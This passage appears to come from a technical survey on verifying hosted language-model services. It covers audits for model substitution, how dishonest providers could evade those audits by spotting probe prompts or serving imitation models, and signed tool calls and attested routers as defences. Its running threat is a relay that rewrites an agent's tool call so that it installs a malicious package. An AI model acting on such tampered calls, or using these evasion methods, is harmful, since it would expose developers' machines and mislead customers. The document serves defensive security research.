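All three of those endpoints passed the identity check, so the study's most quoted figure is not evidence of a fake model. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but couldn't confirm, that the services ran the real Gemini with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money. The nearly identical scores might also mean that all three services bought access from the same supplier.

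The identity check compared each endpoint's answers to a set of prompts with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers most resembled a different model, and another three matched the right model only loosely. Not all of the 11 look like fraud:

- Six resembled a plainly weaker model. For example, one service's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.
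- Four resembled a newer or larger model than the customer had requested, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of 2.0 Flash.
- One resembled a different version of the same DeepSeek model.

Even the six need some caution, because the check can only name the closest model in its database. Two of them were offered as GPT-5, but the check matched them to GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. They scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33%. These two endpoints were probably running another model that wasn't in the database, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

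False positives don't account for all the failures. In tests on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the check wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure.

Price did not predict the loss of accuracy across the 24 endpoints, although 24 is few enough that a moderate relationship could easily have been missed. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its endpoint failed the check.

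### Fingerprint prompts

A fingerprint test identifies a model by patterns in its answers. The crudest version asks the model who made it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that this test became much less accurate when a hidden instruction told the model to claim to be Meta's Llama. The models could also rarely state their own size, so even without such an instruction, asking wouldn't distinguish a large model from a small one in the same family.

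LLMmap, the test used in the shadow API audit, sends a fixed set of prompts chosen because models answer them differently. It turns the answers into a list of numbers and measures the distance to stored results for known models. The nearest known model is the best guess at what the endpoint is serving, but a large distance means even that model is a poor match.

A cheaper method uses questions that hardly need a language model at all. Models asked to pick a random number tend to favour certain numbers, and different models have different favourites. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turn this into a statistical test:

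1. Ask the official endpoint to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Repeat the question many times and count the answers.
2. Do the same at the suspect endpoint.
3. For each question, calculate a *p*-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both endpoints behaved the same way.
4. Combine the *p*-values for all the questions into one, using a method that gives weight to a single very revealing question even if the others show nothing.

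Suppose the official endpoint returns 7 in 40 of 50 answers and the relay returns it in 15 of 50. Chance would almost never produce that difference. With five questions and 250 requests to the relay, the test detected most substitutions among 16 models. The requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents on the four models with cost estimates.

A positive result shows that two endpoints behave differently, but not why. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, a small change to the system prompt or settings was enough to produce a positive result even though the model was the same. *KBF* (2026), which uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, warns that its own results have the same limitation. The test also has a built-in error rate, so at the usual 5% threshold, an audit of 100 honest relays should produce about five false alarms.

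### Testing whether two sets of outputs match

Fingerprints work best when the substitute is a different model. A provider can also save money by quantizing the requested model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. The quantized model's outputs follow nearly the same patterns as the original's, so a test has to detect small differences across all of them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The customer collects one set of responses from a trusted copy of the model, *P*, and another from the API, *Q*, using the same prompts and settings. The test then asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

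MMD = E<sub>P,P</sub>[*k*] + E<sub>Q,Q</sub>[*k*] − 2 E<sub>P,Q</sub>[*k*]

Here *k* measures how similar two responses to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both responses have the same token. The first term is the average similarity between two responses from the trusted copy, the second between two from the API, and the third between one from each.

Suppose two responses from the trusted copy agree in 12 positions on average, and so do two responses from the API. If a response from the trusted copy and one from the API also agree in 12 on average, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree in only nine, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether 6 is large, the customer shuffles the responses between the two sets, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of those shuffles give 6 or more, the *p*-value is about 1%.

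In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test detected a range of changes, including quantization and watermarking, with a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. It also detected a small amount of extra training on code in a Llama model, even though none of the test prompts involved code. This suggests that a reseller who fine-tunes an open model to add a backdoor might leave traces elsewhere in the model's output, although the researchers didn't test backdoors.

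Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 as differing from Meta's published weights. The companies were established ones, including Amazon and Perplexity, and the differences could have come from quantization or an error in the settings. But some differences were large, and one of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

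Cai and colleagues obtained much weaker results. On the smaller models they tested, the power to detect 8-bit quantization stayed below 20%. Classifiers trained to recognize a model's style chose correctly between an original and its compressed version only about half the time. Benchmarks were little help either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test before compression and 77.84% after. A difference this small may not matter much to a customer, but compression could still affect a particular task more than the average suggests.

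Customers can run equality tests without the provider's agreement. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found no other check on which model is running that a customer could carry out alone. The test needs a reference to compare against. For an open model, this can be the published weights. A customer of a relay can use the official API, as Zhang and colleagues did. Someone who suspects the official provider of a closed model can only compare its current answers with older ones, which may show that something changed but not whether the earlier model was the right one.

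### Why selective substitution defeats the tests

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. Suppose an endpoint sends a random 2% of requests to a cheaper model, and the customer has a test that recognizes every substituted response. Each probe still has a 98% chance of reaching the right model, so the chance that 50 probes all miss the substitution is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%.

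| Share of requests substituted at random | Chance that 50 probes all miss it | Probes needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 14 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Real tests do worse because they usually can't judge a single response. If the test recognized only half of the substituted responses, 50 probes would miss a 2% substitution rate about 61% of the time. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, equality testing did no better than chance when only 20% of the responses came from the compressed model. Newer methods try to estimate the share of substituted responses directly. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) does this and also identifies the likely substitute.

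A provider that substitutes a cheaper model on 2% of requests saves at most about 2% of the cost of running the model. To save much more, it has to substitute often, and a random audit will probably catch it. An attacker who wants to run a command on a developer's machine may need only one response, so the same audits are much better at exposing cheap models than forged tool calls.

All these calculations assume that probes and ordinary requests are equally likely to be sent to the cheap model. A provider can break that assumption by recognizing the probes and sending them to the real model. No number of probes will then reveal the substitution, even if every ordinary request goes to the cheap model.

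Audit prompts may not be hard for a provider to recognize. Benchmark questions are public, and someone who asks for a random colour 50 times is probably running a test, since a coding agent's long requests look very different. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) distinguishes providers that substitute models without looking at the traffic, those that filter out known audit prompts, and those that try to imitate the real model's answers.

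A provider can pass off a weak model as a stronger one even without knowing the exact test questions. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) fine-tuned weak models to imitate stronger ones, and the imitations passed several common fingerprint tests.

Customers can make filtering harder by hiding probes among real work. For instance, a developer could send old coding requests to both the suspect endpoint and a trusted one, then compare the responses. But long coding responses vary a lot, so the comparison would need many expensive requests, and many relay customers don't have access to a trusted endpoint. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating checks daily or every few thousand requests, because a service can change its supplier after passing the first check.

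### Recomputing samples of the inference

Someone with a copy of the model can check actual responses instead of sending probes. Rerunning a prompt and looking for an identical response is not a reliable check, because an honest provider's response can differ too. Models normally choose tokens partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together, which can change the response. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with the randomness off, and the responses never exactly matched those from their local copy.

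*TOPLOC* (2025) checks whether a provider ran the right model by comparing the model's internal calculations. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them into 256 bytes. A verifier runs the prompt and response through its own copy of the model and checks that its values match the provider's, with some tolerance for rounding. This is faster than generating the response again because a model can process existing text all at once.

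The record shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. This is a serious gap for an agent host, because a hostile provider could write a malicious tool call by hand, run the genuine model over it, and send a valid record.

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens itself. At each step the model gives every possible token *i* a score *ℓ*<sub>i</sub>. The software adds random noise *g*<sub>i</sub>, scaled by a setting called temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

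*z*<sub>i</sub> = *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>i</sub>

The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. A verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise, so the choice of token is no longer random from its point of view. It calculates the totals with its own copy of the model and finds the token *t̂* that should have won. If the provider sent *t*\* instead, the penalty is the difference between the two totals:

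penalty = *z*(*t̂*) − *z*(*t*\*)

The penalty is zero when the tokens agree, which happened more than 98% of the time with honest providers. Rounding causes occasional small penalties, while the wrong model or settings cause larger and more frequent ones. Averaging the penalties over 300 tokens distinguished models compressed to four bits from the originals almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens.

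A forged package name would probably produce large penalties because the model would have chosen other tokens. To detect them, the verifier would have to replay that response and check individual tokens as well as the average. Karvonen and colleagues recommend replaying only a random sample of responses, which is enough to find a systematic fault but would usually miss a single attack.

Customers can already use a simpler version of this check with open models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise. But a dishonest provider could serve the right model only at that setting. Checking ordinary traffic requires the provider to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it uses the seed.

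None of this helps a customer of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that such a customer doesn't have the weights, the seed or the full prompt that the provider builds. A signed receipt can't replace them, because it comes from the party the customer is trying to check.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a provider prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the weights, but they are still slow to produce. FlashProve, the most efficient system that *FlashProve-Next* identifies, takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt. It also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which can give different answers from the version customers use, so an honest provider may be unable to prove its own response.

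Recent designs reduce the work of verification by checking only a sample. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider commits to a small record of every request, and an auditor later demands a full check of fewer than one in 100,000. The commitments slow the service by less than 1%. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples parts of the calculation and covers models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recomputes selected blocks of a proprietary model inside attested hardware.

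Committing first works well against selective substitution because the provider can't give audited requests special treatment if it doesn't know which ones the auditor will choose. But the provider has to agree to the scheme, and auditing one request in 100,000 would almost certainly miss a single forged tool call.

Recomputation can't find a backdoor that is part of the named model. The verifier's copy has the same weights and would produce the same harmful tool call, so the check would pass. Recomputation would catch a reseller that added the backdoor to its own copy, if the sample included enough responses that the change affected.

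### Hiding the text from the provider

A customer who trusts the provider to run the model correctly, but not to keep its prompts private, has a different problem. AlienLM tries to solve it by translating prompts into a secret language that the model can learn but the provider can't read. Kim and Kang's method works as follows:

1. The customer's software takes the model's vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens and pairs each token with another. The list of pairs is the secret key.
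2. It translates hundreds of thousands of training examples by swapping every token for its partner, and uploads them to the provider's fine-tuning service. The model learns to read and write the new language.
3. From then on, the software translates each prompt before sending it and translates the response back. "Hello World", for example, becomes "Dear crazy" followed by punctuation.

Kim and Kang pair tokens that are spelled differently but have related meanings, such as two nearby numbers, because the model learns these swaps more easily. They can't see the inner workings of a closed model, so they use an open one to judge relatedness. Training through a commercial service costs a few hundred dollars.

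Across seven benchmarks, the translated versions of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters kept 82% to 87% of the original score. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 64.8% to 52.9%, or to 37.0% with randomly chosen pairs.

Kim and Kang then tried to break the code. Counting how often each token appeared recovered fewer than 0.01% of them, and an attacker with the fine-tuned model's weights recovered about 0.11%. The most successful attack pooled 1,000 translated examples leaked by several users of the same key and recovered 6.05%.

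These results are encouraging but aren't a guarantee, and Kim and Kang don't claim one. A fixed swap of tokens is a substitution cipher, which people have broken for centuries by studying how often symbols occur. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes attacks that use the same weakness, including one that trains a language model to decipher the text. *DeepInvert* (2026) warns that shuffling a vocabulary gives limited protection by itself, though it assumes an attacker who sees the model's internal values as well as the text.

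Recovering exact tokens may also be the wrong measure of privacy. One of Kim and Kang's examples is a request to replace an Amazon access key and update a web address. The fully translated version still contains "Rotation", "accessibility", "keyValue", "secretive" and "Endpoints". The key is scrambled, but a curious employee could guess what the message is about. The pairs have related meanings so that the model can learn them, which also helps a human reader.

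AlienLM still requires the provider to offer fine-tuning, which many don't offer for their strongest models, and to carry out both the training and the inference faithfully. The customer has to keep the key secret. Message lengths remain visible, and the fine-tuning weakens some of the model's safety training.

It is also unproven for agents, since the benchmarks didn't involve tool calls. Providers expect tool names and arguments in a fixed, readable format, and leaving them readable would reveal many of the details the translation is meant to hide. Translating them as well would mean bypassing the provider's tool-calling system. And if a coding agent lost nearly a fifth of its accuracy, the host would carry out more mistaken actions.

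## Signing responses so that changes can be detected

A host behind a router has no access to the model's original tool call, but the provider could sign the call before sending it to the router. The host would then check the signature and refuse to run a call that had changed on the way.

As in the TLS handshake, the signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signer computes the message's hash, a short value that changes if any part of the message changes, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. If the message is altered after signing, the check fails.

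### How email does it

Email already works this way, under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). A message may pass through several mail servers, each of which can read and alter it. The sender's server signs the body and selected headers, such as the subject, and the sender's domain publishes the public key in its DNS records. The recipient's server looks up the key and verifies the signature.

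Mail servers often add headers or adjust spacing, so DKIM lets the sender leave some headers unsigned and allow small changes in spacing. An attacker can still delete the signature, and a recipient who doesn't know that the sender signs its mail won't notice. Domain owners use a second standard, DMARC, to publish a policy for mail that fails the checks. A signature for tool calls must also remain valid after harmless reformatting, and the host must notice when it is missing.

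### Why signing the exact bytes fails

Most model APIs send responses as JSON, a text format for structured data. These two lines contain the same tool call:

```
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "npm install lodash"}}
{"arguments":{"command":"npm install lodash"},"name":"shell"}
```

A host would treat the two lines identically, but their hashes differ. If an honest router received the first line and wrote out the second, a signature over the original bytes would no longer match. The host would reject a genuine response, and after a few such errors the developer would probably turn the check off.

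Luo and colleagues compared signatures that covered different amounts of a response, using 439 pairs of original and altered responses from APPS, a programming benchmark. Signatures over the raw bytes rejected honest traffic whenever a router reordered a field. Signatures that included the model's prose rejected every reformatted response, and those that left out the tool call detected no tampering.

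Encrypting everything between the host and the provider would prevent tampering, but it would also hide the model's name, which the router needs to choose a provider.

### How sign-c signs and checks a tool call

sign-c, the design that Luo and colleagues propose, signs only the part of a response that the host acts on. It places a gateway in front of the model and a small program called a shim beside the host. Neither the host nor the model's API has to change. In the build-fixing example it works as follows:

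1. The shim signs the host's request with its own key and sends it through the router to the gateway.
2. The gateway checks this signature and passes the request to the model.
3. The gateway reduces the response to a standard form, κ(*c*). This lists the tool calls in order, with each call's identifier, name and arguments, and adds the finish reason, a field that shows why the model stopped. Here the list has one entry, the command to install lodash.
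4. The gateway signs a short record, *b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩, where *s* is the session, *t* is the turn, *H* is a hash function, *q* is the request and *c* is the part of the response that determines the action.
5. The router forwards the response and the signature.
6. The shim puts the response it received into the same standard form and rebuilds the record. It passes the tool call to the host only if the record matches and the signature is valid.

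If the router had replaced lodash with another package, the hash of κ(*c*) would differ and the shim would discard the call. The router also can't reuse a signed call from an earlier turn or another request, because the record identifies the turn and the request.

The request needs protection too. A router that changed the developer's instructions could make the model write a harmful call, which the gateway would then sign without detecting the change. Luo and colleagues define the standard form in terms of tool calls and the finish reason, so an implementation would have to make sure the form also covers the instructions in a request.

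sign-c leaves the model's explanation unsigned, so a router can still rewrite it to mislead the developer. Some agents run code directly from the model's text instead of from a tool call. For those, the standard form would have to include that code.

With an optional encryption layer, the shim and the gateway encrypt the message body and leave only routing fields, such as the model's name, readable. This would keep a password in the build log private, which a signature alone can't do. But it would stop an honest router from converting the body between providers' formats, and whoever runs the gateway can still read everything.

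### If the router removes the signature

A router could delete the signature to make the response look like one from a provider that doesn't sign. The shim therefore stores a pin for each route, which records whether the provider signs and which public key it uses. If the pin lists the provider as signing and a response arrives without a signature, the shim rejects it.

The pin has to reach the shim by a path the router doesn't control, or the router could substitute its own key. A shim that can contact the provider directly fetches the pin from the provider's domain over TLS. If all traffic has to go through the router, the shim comes with its pins built in, much as browsers come with a list of sites to contact only over encrypted connections. The developer then has to trust whoever distributes the shim, because a relay operator who also supplied it could build in a false key.

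With the right pins, a router can't make the host act on a forged or unsigned call. It can refuse to forward responses, but the developer would notice.

Checking signatures without pins gives much less protection. The open-source library *llm_sign* has a mode that lets clients accept both signed and unsigned providers. This is convenient while few providers sign, but a router can defeat it by deleting the signature, unless the host separately requires one.

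### What the sign-c test measured

Luo and colleagues replayed 353 responses from APPS and 58 from Django that their Relay Tampering Attack had altered, and the shim rejected all of them. It accepted all the matching originals and 694 genuine responses from the agent benchmark AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, sign-c reduced the attack's success rate to zero, and the agent completed 80.9% of its tasks, about six percentage points less than with no attack and no defence.

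The perfect detection rate is unsurprising, since any change to a signed field changes its hash. The lack of false rejections is more informative, because a badly chosen standard form would have caused legitimate responses to be rejected. However, the test covered only reordered fields and altered spacing on one router program, new-api. It did not include routers that reassemble streams or convert between providers' formats. Even for the traffic tested, zero false rejections in 694 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 230, and a long coding turn can involve hundreds of responses.

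Signing, checking and encryption added a median of 2.97 milliseconds. The model took a median of 17.8 seconds to respond, so Luo and colleagues report an added latency of 0.0167%. If the model answered in one second, the same work would add about 0.3%, which is still too little to notice.

No provider took part in the test. Luo and colleagues held the signing key and ran the gateway themselves, on the same router software that carried the attack. The test therefore shows that the check works and adds little overhead once a trustworthy party signs. In real use the provider would have to hold the key, because a router operator who held it could sign anything.

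### AEX and the hash chain for streams

*AEX* describes a protocol of the same name that signs the whole response, including the text, and specifies how to sign a stream. The client asks for a signature by adding a field to its request. The issuer, normally the provider, returns signed commitments in an extra field. A commitment is a hash of data in a standard form that ignores field order and spacing, so anyone with the data can recompute it.

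The request commitment covers the request as the client sent it. Because some gateways legitimately add fields, the client can choose to cover every field, all except a named few, or only a named few. In the last case, the commitment also records which of the named fields were absent, so a router can't add a tool list without detection to a request that had none. The client can also include a random number so that an old signed response to an identical request won't pass as a new one.

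The output commitment covers the response. For a response that arrives all at once, it is a single hash. For a stream, AEX uses a hash chain, in which each value depends on the one before. Leaving out some fixed labels, the formulas are:

chain<sub>0</sub> = SHA-256(*r*, *e*)

*H*<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(*i*, *C*<sub>i</sub>)

chain<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(chain<sub>i−1</sub>, *H*<sub>i</sub>)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, *r* is the request commitment, and *C*<sub>i</sub> is the chunk in position *i*. The commitment *e* covers the request after any permitted changes and equals *r* if there were none. The issuer signs the last value in the chain.

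Simple arithmetic can stand in for SHA-256 to show why this works. Suppose the install command arrives in three chunks, "npm", "install" and "lodash". Each chunk's hash is its position multiplied by its number of letters. The chain starts at 5, and each new value is three times the previous value plus the chunk's hash.

| Chunks the host receives | Calculation | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| npm, install, lodash (the original) | 15 + 3 = 18; 54 + 14 = 68; 204 + 18 = 222 | 222 |
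| npm, lodash (one deleted) | 15 + 3 = 18; 54 + 12 = 66 | 66 |
| npm, lodash, install (reordered) | 15 + 3 = 18; 54 + 12 = 66; 198 + 21 = 219 | 219 |
| npm, install (cut short) | 15 + 3 = 18; 54 + 14 = 68 | 68 |

The issuer signs 222, so the host rejects the other three versions. An attacker could easily find different chunks that also give 222 with this arithmetic, but SHA-256 makes such a search infeasible.

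A host should wait for the final signature before it runs a tool call. The issuer can also sign checkpoints during the stream, so that if the connection drops, the host can tell how much of the response was genuine.

### Receipts for permitted changes

An honest router may merge two chunks into one, and a company's gateway may remove customers' names from a response. Either change would break the signature, so AEX lets intermediaries account for their changes with receipts. A receipt is a signed statement that a named intermediary turned data with one commitment into data with another, under a stated policy. Receipts for a request have to link the commitment for the client's original to the commitment for the version the provider processed, without gaps. Receipts for a response run from the output the provider signed to the output the client received.

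The host can see from a receipt that the gateway changed the response, but it doesn't receive the original, so it can't judge the change. It should accept receipts only from intermediaries it already trusts, such as the employer's gateway. A developer who uses an unknown relay should accept no receipts, because the relay could replace lodash with a malicious package and sign a receipt for the change.

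sign-c should need no receipt for merged chunks, because it signs the finished tool calls and not the pieces in which they arrive. AEX protects the explanatory text as well, but depends more on routers to leave responses alone or account for what they change.

The evidence for AEX is preliminary. Its prototype ran on one computer with a simulated provider and two proxies, and passed 60 automated tests. Median verification time was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. Nobody has yet reported how often ordinary routers would break its signatures.

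### Existing standards and a proposal modelled on email

HTTP Message Signatures, an existing general web standard, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a request or response, such as the path, particular headers or the status code (http.dev). To cover the body, the sender signs a header containing a hash of the body's bytes, so the check fails if the JSON is reformatted along the way. Luo and colleagues add that the standard doesn't make it possible to detect that a signature has been removed. It could still work well if the router forwards bodies unchanged and the host rejects unsigned responses.

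The recipient also needs the right public key. *HTTP Signature Keys* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026) proposes several ways for a signer to supply its key, including a web address tied to an identified signer. If the key came only from the router, the recipient could not tell whether it belonged to the provider.

*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) follows email more closely. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. The provider would attach a signature, called a seal, to its responses. A separate party, the registrar, would publish a signed register that lists each provider's public keys and the endpoints that may serve its models. The provider's DNS record would point to its entry in the register and show whether it seals every response. If the provider declares that it does, a missing seal would count as a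 failure.

The draft suits chatbots better than agents. Its seal covers the assistant's text and not the JSON around it, so a tool call outside that text would be unsigned. A verifier must also refuse to attribute a response to the provider if it came from an unlisted endpoint, even if the seal is valid. Developers therefore couldn't use the draft to check responses from a relay the provider hasn't approved.

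### Proofs drawn from TLS sessions

The VET framework by Grigor and colleagues can show where a response came from without the provider's help, using proofs drawn from TLS sessions. An ordinary recording of a session wouldn't convince a third party, because the client and server share the same encryption keys after the handshake, so the client could have written the server's messages itself.

VET's implementation solves this with TLSNotary, which adds a notary to the connection. The client and the notary each hold part of the client's keys and have to cooperate to exchange messages with the server. The notary never sees the readable text. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to what the client and server sent. The client can then show parts of the exchange to anyone and keep others hidden, such as its API key.

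Grigor and colleagues built VET for agents whose operator might cheat, such as a trading agent whose investors want evidence that the model chose the trades. A router could in principle use the same method by connecting to the provider with a notary's help and passing the proof to the host. The provider wouldn't have to change its systems, but the router would have to cooperate, and a dishonest notary could help it forge a response. VET also doesn't stop someone from reusing an old proof.

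The proofs slow an agent down. In one test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct request took 1.8 seconds. With a proof, the first message took 2.5 seconds and the 32nd took 6.6, because each request resent a longer history. The researchers' own notaries handled at most 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, which a coding agent that has read a few source files could easily exceed. The trading agent averaged 5.8 seconds per decision, which is acceptable for occasional trades but would be tedious over hundreds of tool calls.

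### The limits of a valid signature

A valid signature shows that someone with the provider's key issued the response, but the response may still be harmful. If a malicious web page causes the model to install a dangerous package, the provider will still sign that tool call. An intruder in the provider's systems might also get valid signatures, just as LiteLLM's compromised release system signed malware in October.

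A signature also doesn't prove that the named model ran, because a provider can sign a false name. Flores points out that the customer would then hold lasting evidence of the false claim. The evidence could help in a dispute, but the customer would first have to discover the substitution by other means.

EigenLabs signs every response from its EigenAI service. A successful signature check proves only that EigenLabs vouched for the model, prompt and output, but *Verify Signature* overstates this by telling customers that it proves they are "authentic". EigenLabs also joins the signed parts without separators, so the signed text alone doesn't show where the prompt ends and the output begins. Flores avoids this kind of ambiguity by signing the length of the response.

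### Whether providers sign tool calls

Published surveys up to the autumn of 2026 found no major provider that signed tool calls in a form a host could check. Liu and colleagues found none in April. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they proposed a signed envelope containing the model's name, the tool's name and arguments, the finish reason and a random number from the client.

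Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared four large providers in September:

| Provider | What it offers | Can the host verify a tool call? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signatures on blocks of the model's reasoning | No, only the provider's API checks them |
| Google | Signatures on reasoning and, from Gemini 3, on tool calls | No, only the provider's API checks them |
| OpenAI | A check that tool calls fit their schema | No, there is no signature |
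| Amazon Bedrock | Audit logs | No, there is no signature for each call |

Ansari nevertheless rates tool-call signing as "currently deployable", because Anthropic and Google already use the basic technology in production. The rating covers signatures that only the provider can verify, and Ansari notes that letting others verify them would need further specification.

The existing signatures protect the provider from altered history, but they don't protect the host. A host sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, and the provider checks that it's genuine. Suppose a router replaces lodash with a malicious package in a tool call and leaves the signed reasoning alone. The host has no key to check anything with, so it installs the package. It then sends the altered call back as part of the history, and the router restores the original before forwarding it, so the provider's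 check passes. Even if the router didn't restore the call and the provider rejected the request, the package would already be on the developer's machine.

OpenAI's encrypted reasoning blocks have the same limitation, because the tool call next to them is readable and unsigned.

Smaller services such as EigenLabs and Phala show that signing is practical. Phala runs a gateway in attested hardware that signs receipts containing hashes of the exact request and response, including streamed responses. The blogger meawoppl (2026) estimates that a large provider could add signatures in an afternoon, but this leaves out the work of agreeing on a standard format and protecting the signing key.

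meawoppl thinks the real obstacle is money. Customers could pass on or resell a signed answer, and each reuse might replace a paid request. That may be a concern for a legal analysis, but nobody will buy a signed command to install lodash, and a provider could sign tool calls alone. Providers may have a better reason to hesitate about relays that get around their regional restrictions, because signatures would make those relays safer to use. On the other hand, signatures would also help paying customers who run their own gateways.

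*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence has to suit the incentives of users, routers and providers. It proposes adding protections in phases, each with some immediate benefit. Xie and colleagues assume that clients can't count on providers to add protections, and try to secure the router instead.

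## Running routers and models inside attested hardware

A router has to decrypt a request before forwarding it, but it can do this without letting its operator read the request. In June 2026 Xie and colleagues described AEGIS, a router that decrypts requests only inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose code and memory the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. AEGIS works with existing providers without requiring them to sign anything or change their systems. Other companies use similar hardware to run the model itself.

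### Enclaves, measurements and attestation

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of every program. Enclave hardware blocks this access. A router operator with full administrative rights can still stop the enclave or cut its network connection, but can't read its memory.

A remote developer also needs to know which program the enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the program image it loads. This hash is called the measurement. The hardware then signs a statement that contains the measurement, using a key that traces back to the hardware's maker. This signed statement is the attestation. The developer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

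A dishonest operator could run a genuine enclave, copy its attestation, and show the copy to clients while another program handled their traffic. To prevent this, the client sends a fresh random number. The enclave includes that number in the attestation, along with a hash of its TLS certificate. The client can then verify that the attestation is new and that the encrypted connection ends inside the attested enclave.

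A measurement identifies code but doesn't show that the code is safe. The hardware would also sign the measurement of a program that copies every password to a file. The client needs a separate reason to trust a program, usually that someone has read its source code.

But the enclave runs an image built from the source code, and ordinary build tools can produce slightly different images from the same source, for instance because they record the build time. Each image would have a different measurement. A reproducible build fixes the tools and settings so that everyone who builds the same source gets the same image. A reader of the source can then calculate the measurement to expect.

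### How AEGIS handles a request

AEGIS leaves most of the router outside the enclave, including customer accounts, billing and the storage of provider keys. The enclave contains only the end of the client's TLS connection, the code that relays messages and a list of permitted destinations. A request passes through these steps:

1. **Publish.** For each release, the operator publishes the source code, the build instructions and the resulting measurement. The operator signs all three and enters them in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can remove or change an entry without detection.
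2. **Audit and pin.** The client reads the source, perhaps with a coding agent's help, and rebuilds the image. If the measurement matches the published one and the log contains the entry, the client's software stores, or pins, the measurement.
3. **Attest.** At the start of a session, a small program beside the host, called a sidecar, asks the enclave for an attestation. It checks the signature, the measurement, the random number and the certificate, and confirms that debugging is off.
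4. **Send.** The sidecar sends the request and the customer's router key only if every check passes.
5. **Relay.** The enclave asks the operator's software which provider account to use. The answer can name a provider but can't contain a network address. The enclave finds the address in its own list, attaches the operator's provider key and forwards the body of the request unchanged.
6. **Return.** The enclave passes the response back byte for byte. It tells the operator's software only the token counts, the status and the time taken.

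In the build-fixing example, the operator would see encrypted data and a bill for perhaps 1,240 tokens, but not the build log or the command to install lodash.

The transparency log makes it harder to give one client a clean release and another a malicious one, since both would have to appear in the public log. A dishonest log operator could still show different entries to different clients. A single client can't detect this, so outside monitors have to compare the entries they see.

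The list of destinations has to be inside the measured image. Otherwise, the operator could supply the address of an attacker's server, and unmodified relay code would send the developer's conversation there. Fixing the list makes the relay less flexible, because adding a provider changes the measurement and clients have to check the new release. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) argues that a useful cloud gateway can't fix every routing choice in one image, and proposes an attested gateway whose routes can change.

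Pinning would also have helped against a release like LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious October version that the company's own release system built and signed. Such a release would have a new measurement, and clients that had pinned the old one would refuse to connect. But AEGIS also lets clients accept any measurement signed with a trusted key, so that users don't have to rebuild each release. Those clients would be exposed to a malicious release if an attacker gained control of the signing process.

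### Why the check comes before sending

Clients can check some attested gateways only after the response arrives. Xie and colleagues compare AEGIS with one such gateway, an open-source one from OpenGradient that runs in an enclave and signs a hash of each response. A late check can still stop a forged tool call if the host runs nothing until the check passes, but it can't protect a password in the request, because the gateway has already received it.

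When a response is streamed, a host may run a tool call as soon as the call is complete, so a signature at the end of the response would come too late. In AEGIS, every piece of the response travels over a connection that the client has already verified. People can also skip or misread a manual check, whereas the sidecar won't send the request without a check.

One advantage of signed receipts over AEGIS is that the developer can show them to someone else later. AEGIS protects the live connection and leaves no such evidence, though an operator could add receipts.

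### What the AEGIS tests found

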